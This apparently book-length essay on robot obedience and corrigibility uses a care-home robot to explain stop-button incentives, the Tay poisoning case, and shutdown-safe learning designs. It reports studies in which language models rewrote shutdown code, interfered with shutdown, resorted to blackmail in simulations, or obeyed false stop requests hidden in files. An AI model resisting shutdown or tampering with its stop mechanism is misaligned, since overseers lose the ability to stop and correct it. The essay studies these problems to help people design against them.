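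The care home's rules might look like this:

| Request | Resident | Nurse | Manager | Visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch something | To her own room or the lounge | Anywhere | Anywhere | To the lounge |
| Cancel a meal | Her own | Any, for medical reasons | Any | No |
| Change the knocking rule | For her own room | Can only propose it | For the building | No |

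These rules stop the prank as long as the robot doesn't mistake the visitor for a nurse, but they don't settle the disagreement between the nurse and the resident.

### Teachers who disagree

The nurse's correction contains a factual claim, that the resident can't hear a knock, and a decision that the robot may go in without an answer. Weighing evidence is a suitable way to handle the factual claim. In the interval method of Sarathy and colleagues, the robot could give the nurse's answer a weight of 0.4 and a visitor's a weight of 0.05. If the robot asks whether the resident can hear a knock, the nurse's "no" moves the interval for "yes" from $[0, 1]$ to $[0, 0.60]$, and a visitor's "yes" then moves it only to $[0.05, 0.62]$.

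A weighted vote shouldn't settle the decision, because a majority could then overrule the resident about her own bedroom. When two people with a say disagree, the robot can ask a named member of staff to decide and meanwhile do whatever is easier to undo. Here it would wait outside and page the nurse, who can take the tablets in herself.

Small weights also give little protection against repeated answers. Twenty "yes" answers, whether from several visitors or just one, raise the interval to $[0.64, 0.86]$ and almost erase the nurse's knowledge.

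### Tay

Microsoft encountered hostile teachers in 2016, when it launched Tay, a chatbot aimed at 18-to-24-year-olds on social media. Tay was soon denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, according to BBC's *Tay*. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. Peter Lee, its head of research, said the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" about this one. He didn't explain how the attack worked, but PCWorld reported a common belief that users asked Tay to repeat phrases, which it then added to its vocabulary.

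If that is right, any stranger could change what Tay said before anybody at Microsoft had looked at the change. Developers of later chatbots generally keep the network's weights fixed during conversations and retrain it on data they have filtered. Developers of learning robots mostly choose who teaches them, as Physical Intelligence does with its expert operators. The choice of teachers matters even more for a connected fleet like AgiBot's, where a bad correction can spread before anybody catches it.

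A care home can't choose its robot's teachers so strictly, because the robot has to learn from the residents. The robot can still obey a correction without immediately learning from it. It would leave a room as soon as a resident told it to, but a member of staff would have to approve any lasting change to its behavior.

### Checks before obeying

Briggs and Scheutz listed five questions for a robot to settle before it accepts an order. Does it know how to do the task? Is it physically able to? Can it do the task now, given its other goals? Does its role oblige it to do this for this person? Would doing it break a norm? They combined the last two in one rule:

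$$\text{obliged}(X) \;\land\; \neg\,\text{permitted}(\text{not } X) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{goal}(X)$$

The robot adopts $X$ as a goal if it owes $X$ to the speaker and nothing permits it to decline. In the demonstration, the robot could decline only because of possible harm to a person or to itself.

A person told a small humanoid robot at the edge of a surface to walk forward. The robot accepted the goal, but its sonar found no support ahead, so it refused and explained why. When the person repeated the order, the robot refused without trying, because its software had stored that there was no support ahead. The person then promised to catch it. The software treated this as an exception to the safety rule, and the robot walked. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* defended such refusals, arguing that nobody could realistically expect robots to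 obey every human they meet.

The demonstration shows more about dialogue than about safety, because the robot accepted a person's promise to catch it without checking that the person could. A robot can perhaps risk damage to itself on a promise, but it shouldn't open someone's bedroom door just because a visitor says, "She won't mind."

It can also be difficult to judge whether a robot is able to do a task. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark for whether robots decline tasks they shouldn't attempt, includes an order to pick up the warm cup when the camera can't show which cup is warm, and a request for the user's favourite snack that doesn't name it. A good robot says what it doesn't know, and in the second case it asks which snack the user wants.

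Someone also has to be able to overrule a mistaken refusal. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, proposed rules for this, shown here with care-home examples:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | No | The lift is broken |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes | A resident wants very hot tea |
| Unsafe for others nearby | No | A carer wants the robot to speed through a crowded lounge |
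| Unsafe for the robot | In an emergency | A nurse sends it through a flooded bathroom |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | A nurse orders it into a bedroom unannounced |
| Inefficient | In an emergency | A carer calls it away from the lunch round |

The robot has to justify its refusal, and the person has to show that they have authority and accept liability. When the robot's objection is ethical or legal, Slavkovik and colleagues also want a structured dialogue before it complies.

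They forbid overrides that endanger bystanders because bystanders can't consent to the risk. By the same reasoning, the nurse shouldn't be able to override the resident's privacy merely by accepting liability, since the resident is the one who loses privacy. They also allow overrides that endanger the user, which is hard to reconcile with their own example of a robot guide dog that refuses to lead its blind owner in front of a car and gives the owner no override. It would be better to ask who bears the harm and whether that person understands and agrees to it.

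### How people take a refusal

People seem to listen when a robot objects. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues describe, people told a small robot to knock down towers of coloured cans, including a red one it had just built. The robot protested about the red tower, showed signs of distress if the person insisted, and gave in after three repeated requests. When it first protested, nearly everyone who still had other towers left sent it to one of those instead. Most of those who came back to the red tower ordered the robot to knock it down again, but between a third and a half ended the task before the robot gave in. Later versions with a different robot body and with written protests had similar effects. A hidden human operator controlled the robot, so the experiments tested people's reactions rather than a machine's moral judgment.

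The wording of a refusal also matters. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, showed 58 people videos of a robot teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint or to look for money in the absent student's wallet. The robot answered with a mild question, such as whether the student was sure about asking this, or with a rebuke that called the request wrong.

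Viewers judged the rebuke far too harsh for the hint, and they liked the robot clearly less after it. Weaker evidence suggested that they found the mild question not harsh enough for the wallet, but they did not like the robot significantly less after it. Jackson and colleagues concluded that a robot in doubt should err towards mildness. This is sensible advice for keeping people on good terms with a robot, though viewers of a video have less at stake than a student who has just been told off. In Jackson's later work, people's ratings also varied with the gender of the person and the apparent gender of the robot.

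### Matching the response to the wrong

Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, turned this idea of proportion into a formula. The value of a response $A$ is its moral benefit plus its social benefit, and the social part is always a cost:

$$U_A = \sum_{i}\big(|S_a - S_i| - |S_a - S_c|\big) \;-\; \sum_{i} I_i \, F$$

The sums run over everyone present, including the offender. $S_a$ is how serious the violation is, $S_i$ is how serious person $i$ thinks it is, and $S_c$ is how serious the robot's words make it sound. The first sum is therefore large when the robot corrects people who misjudge the violation. $F$ is the threat to the offender's "face", meaning public self-image, and $I_i$ is how much the offender cares what person $i$ thinks. A longer version also subtracts a penalty for misstating the seriousness.

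In an invented example on a scale of 0 to 10, a visitor asks the robot to open a bedroom door so he can photograph a sleeping resident. The request has a true severity of 8, but the visitor rates it 2 and a carer listening nearby rates it 7. Another time, he asks for a biscuit meant for the residents. That request has a true severity of 2, and he rates it 1 and the carer rates it 2. A mild question conveys a severity of 3 with a face threat of 2, and a rebuke conveys a severity of 8 with a face threat of 5. The $I_i$ values sum to 0.8.

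| Request | Response | Moral part | Social part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Question | −3 | −1.6 | −4.6 |
| Photograph | Rebuke | 7 | −4 | 3 |
| Biscuit | Question | −1 | −1.6 | −2.6 |
| Biscuit | Rebuke | −11 | −4 | −15 |

The rebuke scores higher than the other response for the photograph, but much lower for the biscuit. If refusing without comment scores 0, it is better than either response to the biscuit.

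Wen and Williams call the model naive and list what it leaves out. It treats everyone present alike, although correcting the offender may matter more than correcting an onlooker, and a victim may not want a robot to speak for her. It adds up embarrassment person by person, although ten extra onlookers matter much more to somebody watched by two people than by a hundred, so in a full dining room it could favour silence about a serious wrong. It also counts all embarrassment as bad. Some shame may help people improve, but giving it a positive value would be risky because the robot might then look for chances to humiliate people. The model also takes the norms as given without settling whose they are, and Wen and Williams worry about robots that police behaviour. They haven't tested the model on people, so its main use is to make designers state what they are trading off.

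### Questions that imply willingness

A robot can seem to approve of a wrongful request before it has decided whether to comply. If the visitor says "Hide her handbag" and the robot asks "The brown one or the black one?", he will reasonably conclude that it is willing to hide one of them. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, explain that people ordinarily expect others to ask only for information they need. Many dialogue systems ask such questions automatically when they find an ambiguous word, before any moral check. In earlier studies, people who watched a robot do this thought it more willing to accept the wrongful act, and they came to see the act as more permissible.

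Jackson and Williams changed the order of the steps. Their software simulates each possible meaning of a command in a copy of the robot's model of the world and discards those that are forbidden or impossible. If several meanings remain, the robot asks only about those. If one remains, it states its assumption and goes ahead. If none remain, it explains why it can't do any of them. For example, a robot that may carry a plastic vase but not a fragile one will respond to "Get the vase" by fetching the plastic one and explaining why it isn't fetching the other.

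In one study, 80 people watched a video of an office worker telling a robot to steal the cash box. In one version the robot asked which of two boxes he meant, and in the other it refused to steal either. Viewers of the refusal rated the robot as more intelligent and its answer as more appropriate, and they considered the theft less permissible. The robot's method depends on a complete list of forbidden acts, and it treats an order as well-meant if only one of its possible meanings is innocent. It would also become slow and wordy with an order like "Take the thing to the place", which could have hundreds of meanings.

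### Refusing orders while staying correctable

A robot that refuses to open the bedroom door has judged that the visitor is wrong. The same robot might judge that a carer is wrong to stop it, and refuse her too. Slavkovik and colleagues want people to have "the last word" in at least some cases because machines make mistakes, but a robot that always gave people the last word would also follow instructions it should refuse, such as one to hide the handbag.

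Most of the conflict between refusal and correction disappears if the robot may refuse orders to act but accepts requests to stop. Refusing to open a door and halting in a corridor both leave the robot doing less, so it can do both consistently. Stopping also takes less judgment, because the software only has to recognise the request, whereas refusing well requires it to assess roles, norms and consequences. Uncertainty about what people want gives the robot a further reason to defer. A mistaken stop is also usually easier to put right than a mistaken action. Delivering lunch late, for example, does less harm than intruding on someone.

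Corrections about future behaviour need a separate rule. The robot could readily accept new restrictions, such as "Don't come in before eight", but require proper authority before loosening existing ones, as in "You needn't knock any more". But "Nobody wants lunch" is also a restriction, and obeying it could leave people without a meal. A restriction from someone without authority should therefore carry little weight, perhaps only making the robot hold the trolley while it checks with the kitchen.

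The red-tower experiments suggest that a robot's distress can dissuade people from knocking down some cans, so it could also dissuade a carer from stopping the robot. The robot may tell her that it is carrying hot soup, because she needs to know, but it should already be stopping as it speaks, and it shouldn't plead.

### Stopping while holding a patient

The asymmetry assumes that stopping is harmless, which is false for a robot lifting a patient from bed to chair. If a carer shouts "Stop!" and the motors lose power, the patient may fall. But if the robot continues to the chair because it has classified the request as unwise, it has refused a correction.

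The robot can accept the request and still choose a safe way to carry it out. "Stop" would then mean abandoning the task and reaching a safe state, one the robot can remain in without endangering anyone. Depending on the height and the patient's grip, the robot might hold still or lower her onto the bed.

This leaves the robot some discretion, and a badly designed one could use it to take twenty minutes to finish "safely". Engineers should therefore decide in advance how the robot may finish and how long it may take, and the robot should announce what it is doing. The patient's "stop" should work the same way even if the carer wants to continue, because she may be in pain that nobody else can feel. An instruction to start again is an order to act, so the robot can refuse it until the patient agrees.

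Public opinion may push designers the other way. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, review studies in which people blamed robots more than humans for failing to act in a dilemma. In their own experiment, a repairman had to decide whether to divert a runaway train, killing one miner to save four. Blame averaged 5.3 out of 10 for a robot that advised against diverting the train and 3.4 for a human who gave the same advice, excluding participants who rejected the idea of blaming a robot. A maker who fears such blame might build a robot that keeps going, but the dilemma involved no request to stop, so the results don't support ignoring one.

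### False requests to stop

If a robot obeys stop requests from anyone, any visitor can keep it from working. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, found that false stop requests can paralyse simulated robots run by language models, and that the prompt-level remedies they tested also made the robots less responsive to real hazards.

The robot should still stop for a single request. Suppose a false stop wastes two minutes of staff time, and ignoring a genuine request causes an injury as bad as losing 10,000 minutes. Stopping is then better whenever the chance that the request is genuine exceeds 0.02 per cent ($2/10{,}000$). But two hundred false stops would waste 400 minutes, most of a nurse's shift.

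The home can limit the damage without making the robot harder to stop. Anyone's request would halt it at once and alert the staff, and a nurse could restart it after checking the corridor. If the same visitor kept stopping it, the manager could ask him to leave. The robot should still halt the next time he shouted, because he might have seen a resident on the floor behind it.

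## Why a robot may resist being stopped

Rules about who may stop a robot work only if the robot stops when told to. A robot can have a reason to keep going even if its software works as intended and it has no wish to survive.

### The arithmetic of a stop button

Suppose the care-home robot also patrols the corridors at night, looking for residents who have fallen. Its software scores a finished patrol at 10 and a halted one at 0, and estimates a 0.3 chance that somebody will press the stop button during the patrol. The robot could disable the button first, but the time this takes would lower its score by 1 point.

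$$\text{Comply: } 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7 \qquad\qquad \text{Disable: } 10 - 1 = 9$$

A program that picks the option with the higher average score disables the button. A working button lowers the robot's score by 3 points on average because a halted patrol isn't finished, so disabling it raises the average score if doing so loses fewer than 3 points. If the chance of a press were under 0.1, the robot would score higher on average by leaving the button alone.

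The incentive grows when the robot looks further ahead. If it also counts the next nine patrols and expects nobody to switch it on again after a press tonight, a press would lose it 100 points, and disabling the button would be worth up to 30. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that patience and skill at telling options apart, which make an agent useful, can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

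The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added in 2012 that agents which don't value their own survival would often still need to survive to achieve what they do value. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) builds on both arguments. Self-preservation can be harmless. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, and the psychologist Peter J. Marshall notes that this alarms nobody, according to Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite*. But the vacuum's designers chose that behaviour, while the patrol robot protects itself from its own button without anyone having chosen that it should.

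Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, proved a general version in 2024. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes Thornley's model, in which an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Thornley makes six assumptions, most of them familiar from decision theory, such as that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. So if penalties for noise made a finished patrol worth −5, the care-home robot would have a reason to press its own button.

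### What the argument assumes

The robot can disable the button only if it has a way to do so and knows about it. If none of its software's commands can reach the stop circuit, the best score it can get is 7. The example also assumes that obedience doesn't affect the score. A penalty of 3 for tampering would reduce the 9 to 6, below the 7 it gets otherwise, so the robot would leave the button alone. However, Thornley argues that training an agent to be averse to tampering would be difficult.

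The example also treats a button press as bad luck, but a press is usually evidence that the robot should stop. Suppose people press the button only when the patrol is about to hurt someone, and finishing the patrol would then be worth −20. Disabling the button would score $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-20) - 1 = 0$, while complying would still score 7. Thorstad uses this point to argue that a request to stop should make an agent expect worse results from continuing. Clark similarly accepts that the incentive to resist is limited to agents that regard their goal as settled and see no value in being corrected.

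Thorstad adds that preferences can depend on a request. His dog would rather eat what it has found in the street, but drops it when he tells it to. A robot might likewise prefer finishing its patrol to stopping, yet prefer stopping once somebody has asked it to. Thornley's proof excludes this because it assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from what the tampering leads to.

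This is a good reply for a robot that understands why people interrupt it, but it helps less with the care-home robot, whose original score covered only deliveries and seconds. If a carer had pressed the stop button to protect someone's privacy, that robot would have learned nothing relevant to its score.

Theorists also disagree about how many goals produce the incentive. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping options open, which a machine can't do once it is switched off. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow replies that randomly chosen desires would only bias an agent's choices, and he wouldn't give better than even odds that an agent acts to promote its own survival. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the argument to learned goals by assuming that training doesn't determine an agent's goals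 in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either.

The arithmetic therefore shows an incentive, and Clark concedes that an incentive of unknown size isn't a prediction. The arithmetic also doesn't show that any actual robot does this calculation. Most learned policies don't do it explicitly, although training can produce the same behaviour, as it did with the robot that drifted into the back corridor. People have to test a particular machine to find out whether it resists.

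### Four conditions for a corrigible machine

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four conditions for a corrigible system, which in plain words are:

- It tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, or helps with them.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a stop button, if they break.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

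The patrol robot fails the first condition when it disables its stop button. The failure of the robot in the back corridor is harder to detect, because it halts whenever somebody manages to press the button. It fails the fourth condition because it has learned to stay out of the staff's reach. A robot that invents a spill to put off a carer fails the second, and one that ignores a loose cable behind its stop button fails the third, even though it hasn't resisted anybody. Counting how often a robot halts on request therefore tests only part of corrigibility.

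Soares and colleagues also looked for scoring rules that would make an agent shut down at the press of a button without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. They found none that demonstrably met all their conditions, and described the problem as wide open.

### The robot dog and the red button

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (early 2026) studied the question in a physical robot. Palisade, an American research organisation, told a large language model to patrol a room using a robot dog. The model saw through the dog's camera and issued its movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action.

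When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the shutdown code. It did this in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. It resisted less often when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown, but still did so in some simulated trials.

The model could do this only because Palisade had given it access to the robot's own software, and because the robot stayed on briefly after the button was pressed. It couldn't have rewritten anything if it had been able to send only movement commands, and it wouldn't have had time to if the button had cut power to the motors directly. The test therefore shows what a model may do when its developers leave it able to change the shutdown mechanism, but shows little about a robot with a separate stop circuit. This arrangement is plausible, because a developer might well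 let a language model repair the software of the robot it runs.

The timing also made resistance especially worthwhile. In the patrol example, the robot had to decide before it knew whether anybody would press the button. Once somebody has pressed it, complying scores 0, while disabling the button still scores 9. The trial counts can't show whether the model reasoned this way, and ten trials are too few to establish how often the physical dog would resist.

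### The same behaviour in text

Palisade's researchers had already tested shutdown resistance on a much larger scale without a robot. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model had to solve simple maths problems on a computer, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a message that requesting the next problem would shut the computer down. It could request the problem and leave its task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

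Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when their instructions did not mention allowing it. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that this applied even if the task was unfinished lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

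Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward for a robot supplier, who would naturally put safety rules in the system prompt. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, some models interfered in up to 97 per cent of trials.

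Thorstad cautions against drawing strong conclusions from one task in which continuing harmed nobody. He adds that most of the resistance that persisted under clear instructions came from Grok 4, and that the results for the other twelve models could be evidence that the problem is not widespread.

### Survival or an unfinished task

A model that disables its shutdown might be protecting itself, or it might be trying to finish the job because its instructions don't specify which order takes priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* tried to distinguish between these explanations by running a version of the maths test on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times per condition.

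| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure makes the model look worse than it was, because the team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save results or submit them early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of their runs under the clarified instructions.

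When Gemini disobeyed the plain instruction to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish its task or keep its progress. In 89 per cent of those cases, its reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concluded that the test showed a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions, and wasn't strong evidence of a model pursuing its own agenda.

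BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* reports a small, one-week replication that supports the result. The project ran Palisade's original code on o4-mini, which resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with Palisade's 23.4 per cent. With Google DeepMind's wording, the model resisted in none of 100. But Google DeepMind found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than its own prompts. The Google DeepMind team accepted that resistance could return in a modified test and that the results do not rule out a mild preference for survival.

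Others suspect self-preservation because Palisade's models resisted more often when told they would "never run again", as TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) connects this with simulations in which models facing replacement resorted to blackmail, after researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. Palisade said it had no robust explanation for such behaviour.

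The sentence about never running again is ambiguous evidence, though, because it threatens the model but also implies that the maths will never get done. Google DeepMind's threat to wipe and replace the model changed nothing once the priorities were clear. A general drive to survive should also have appeared when shutdown came after the work was finished, and it didn't. The unfinished task therefore explains the results of these particular tests better than a drive to survive does.

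That doesn't refute the incentive argument, because the patrol robot disables its button for the same reason. A commenter on Google DeepMind's write-up made this objection, arguing that models do see that staying on helps with their task but currently give more weight to explicit instructions, and that developers can't write an instruction for every case. Another commenter replied that protecting one assigned task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment gave evidence only of the former.

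Once the last tray had gone out, a robot that protects only its deliveries would let the care home's night nurse switch it off, while one with a general tendency to preserve itself might not. During the lunch round, a carer pressing the button couldn't tell the two apart. She also couldn't count on the clear wording that worked in the experiments, since a resident who shouts "Get out!" doesn't say whether that overrides the delivery schedule.

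Some reported behaviour doesn't fit either explanation well. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) summarises a study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models defied instructions in order to protect other AI agents from deactivation. In one scenario, a fictional company ordered Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. The task was to shut something down, so wanting to finish it can't explain a refusal, and the model's own survival wasn't directly at stake. But the scenarios were artificial, and a model might have been acting out a familiar kind of story.

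### Newer models

Evidence about shutdown resistance goes out of date quickly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its findings would apply to real use.

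*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting stop requests into recordings of software work. The 63,000 tests used six kinds of request at various points in each recording. Models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the trusted operator. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of tests, depending on the set of tasks.

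In earlier runs, the models had no way to check who had sent the request. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in files and query results that the models read while working, where stopping was the mistake. The results for one set of tasks, carried out by typing commands to a computer, show how the two kinds of error trade off:

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, signature check available | Ignored a genuine request, no check available | Obeyed a hidden false request |
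|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5's results suggest that much apparent resistance can be doubt about who is asking. The model ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it couldn't check and none of those it could. When a check was available, suspicion was also the most common reason models gave for carrying on in these tasks, cited in 38.6 per cent of failures, although few of the suspicious models used the check.

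Across the three sets of tasks, models said in 12 to 26 per cent of failures that the task came first. Kimi K3 confirmed that one shutdown request was genuine but still asked for a delay, because it had finished a fix and not yet submitted it. It also treated an instruction to stop immediately, given in a warning about its computing budget, as a reason to hurry. Biyani and colleagues caution that such statements don't establish a model's real motive, and models gave no explanation for many failures.

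The tests also measured only what a model does after a request arrives. An agent that talked its operator out of ever sending one would get a perfect score while breaking Soares's second condition. In the main benchmark tests, the models also couldn't carry out their commands, and outside AI judges rated most of the recordings as very likely to be tests. A model that drew the same conclusion might have behaved better than it would in real use.

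Low rates of resistance in text may not carry over to robots. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading models harmful instructions, first as text requests and then while the models controlled a two-armed robot in simulation. Refusals fell from 73 per cent to between 18 and 25 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused every harmful request in text, refused none when controlling a physical robot. The study tested orders to act rather than requests to stop, but its results give a care home good reason to test shutdown on the robot it will use.

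## Designs that make a robot accept being stopped

The patrol robot disables its stop button because it would lose points if someone pressed it. Theorists have tried to remove that incentive in six ways: keeping stops from affecting what the robot learns, making it unsure what people want, making up for the points it loses when stopped, having it compare only sequences of events of equal length, scoring its actions as if it had refused every stop, and ranking obedience above the task.

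### Learning that ignores interruptions

A robot that learns from a reward can drift away from places where people stop it, as the care-home robot drifted into the back corridor. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes the same drift in a warehouse. A robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, because carrying matters more. But half the time it rains, and somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, leaving aside the time it takes to go out. The robot learns to stay in and sort, although its owners still want the boxes brought in.

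The remedy starts with how the software records a stop. If it records that the robot tried to carry a box and earned nothing, carrying looks worse than it is. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat a stop as temporarily replacing the robot's own choice of action. The software then records that the robot shut down and earned nothing, which doesn't count against carrying.

The choice of learning rule matters too. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward that will follow if the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

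$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the new situation and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, whereas Sarsa uses the action the robot takes there.

Suppose stepping outside earns the robot 0 and future rewards aren't discounted. Once it is outside, carrying is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Under Q-learning, going outside is worth 1, because the update uses the best next action, carrying, even on days when somebody forces a shutdown. Under Sarsa, it is worth 0.5, the average value of the actions that actually occurred. A robot using Sarsa therefore stays inside to sort for 0.6, while one using Q-learning goes out. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by changing the update after a forced stop to use an action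 drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that robots using Q-learning or a modified version of Sarsa eventually behave as if nobody will ever interrupt them again. The paper extends a weaker version of this result to an idealised agent that no real computer could run. That agent learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, so great intelligence doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption.

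The proofs have an awkward requirement, however. The robot must keep trying every action in every situation, and a button that always worked might prevent this. While the robot is learning, a press therefore takes effect only with a probability $\theta$ that rises towards 1. One schedule that satisfies the proof is

$$\theta_t = 1 - \frac{c}{\ln t}$$

where $t$ counts the robot's steps and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$, the robot would still ignore about 7 per cent of presses after a million steps. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable but slows the learning. Ignored presses do no harm in a simulator, so that is where such a robot should learn.

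The method also assumes that the reward function is already right. The warehouse robot should learn nothing from being stopped for rain, because rain has no bearing on whether carrying boxes is a good idea. But a carer who stops the care-home robot in a resident's doorway is criticising it, and if the robot didn't learn from that stop, it would barge in again the next day. The home needs both kinds of stop, so staff could have one stop button for when the corridor is blocked and another for when the robot has done something wrong, and only the second would affect its training.

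Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting stopped trips from the data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, if carers mostly stop trips that are about to end in a collision, the remaining trips will make a dangerous route look safe.

Planned stops need a different approach, because a robot that acts as if no stop will ever come can't prepare for one. If the home shuts the robot down for an hour at two every morning, the robot shouldn't resist, but it should put down its tray first. Orseau and Armstrong left this problem open, along with the question of whether their method extends to policy search, in which software adjusts a policy directly without estimating the value of each action. Hudson (2026) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the method also requires the robot's description of the world to leave out both the robot and the stop signal, which rules out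 a network whose camera shows it the red button.

### Deference from uncertainty

People usually have a reason for stopping a robot, so the robot can learn something about what they want from being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a small mathematical game. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to a person, $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person allows the action when $U$ is positive and switches the robot off when $U$ is negative.

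Waiting therefore yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise, which is $\max(U, 0)$. This is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, so its average can't be lower than that of acting or of switching off:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad outcome possible.

Suppose the care-home robot is outside a resident's bedroom. Going in is worth +10 if she is waiting for her tablets (probability 0.7) and −20 if she is undressed (probability 0.3), so going straight in is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$ on average. Asking her and waiting for an answer is worth $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$, because she will turn the robot away if she is undressed. This gain depends on her basing her answer on whether the robot should come in. If she instead turned it away at random three times in ten, asking would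 be worth only $0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$, and the robot would do better to go straight in.

People also make mistakes. If the resident gives the wrong answer at a rate $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.7 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.3 \times 20 \times e = 7 - 13e.$$

This exceeds 1 as long as $e$ is below 0.46, so the robot should defer even to somebody whose answers are only slightly better than a coin toss. If the robot is instead 99 per cent sure that going in is fine, going in is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth $9.9 - 10.1e$, so waiting is better only if $e$ is below about 0.02. In the first case the robot should defer to a person who errs one time in ten, but in the second it should not. If the robot has no doubt, it will defer only to somebody who never errs.

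Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for the advantage of waiting, $\Delta$, when the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

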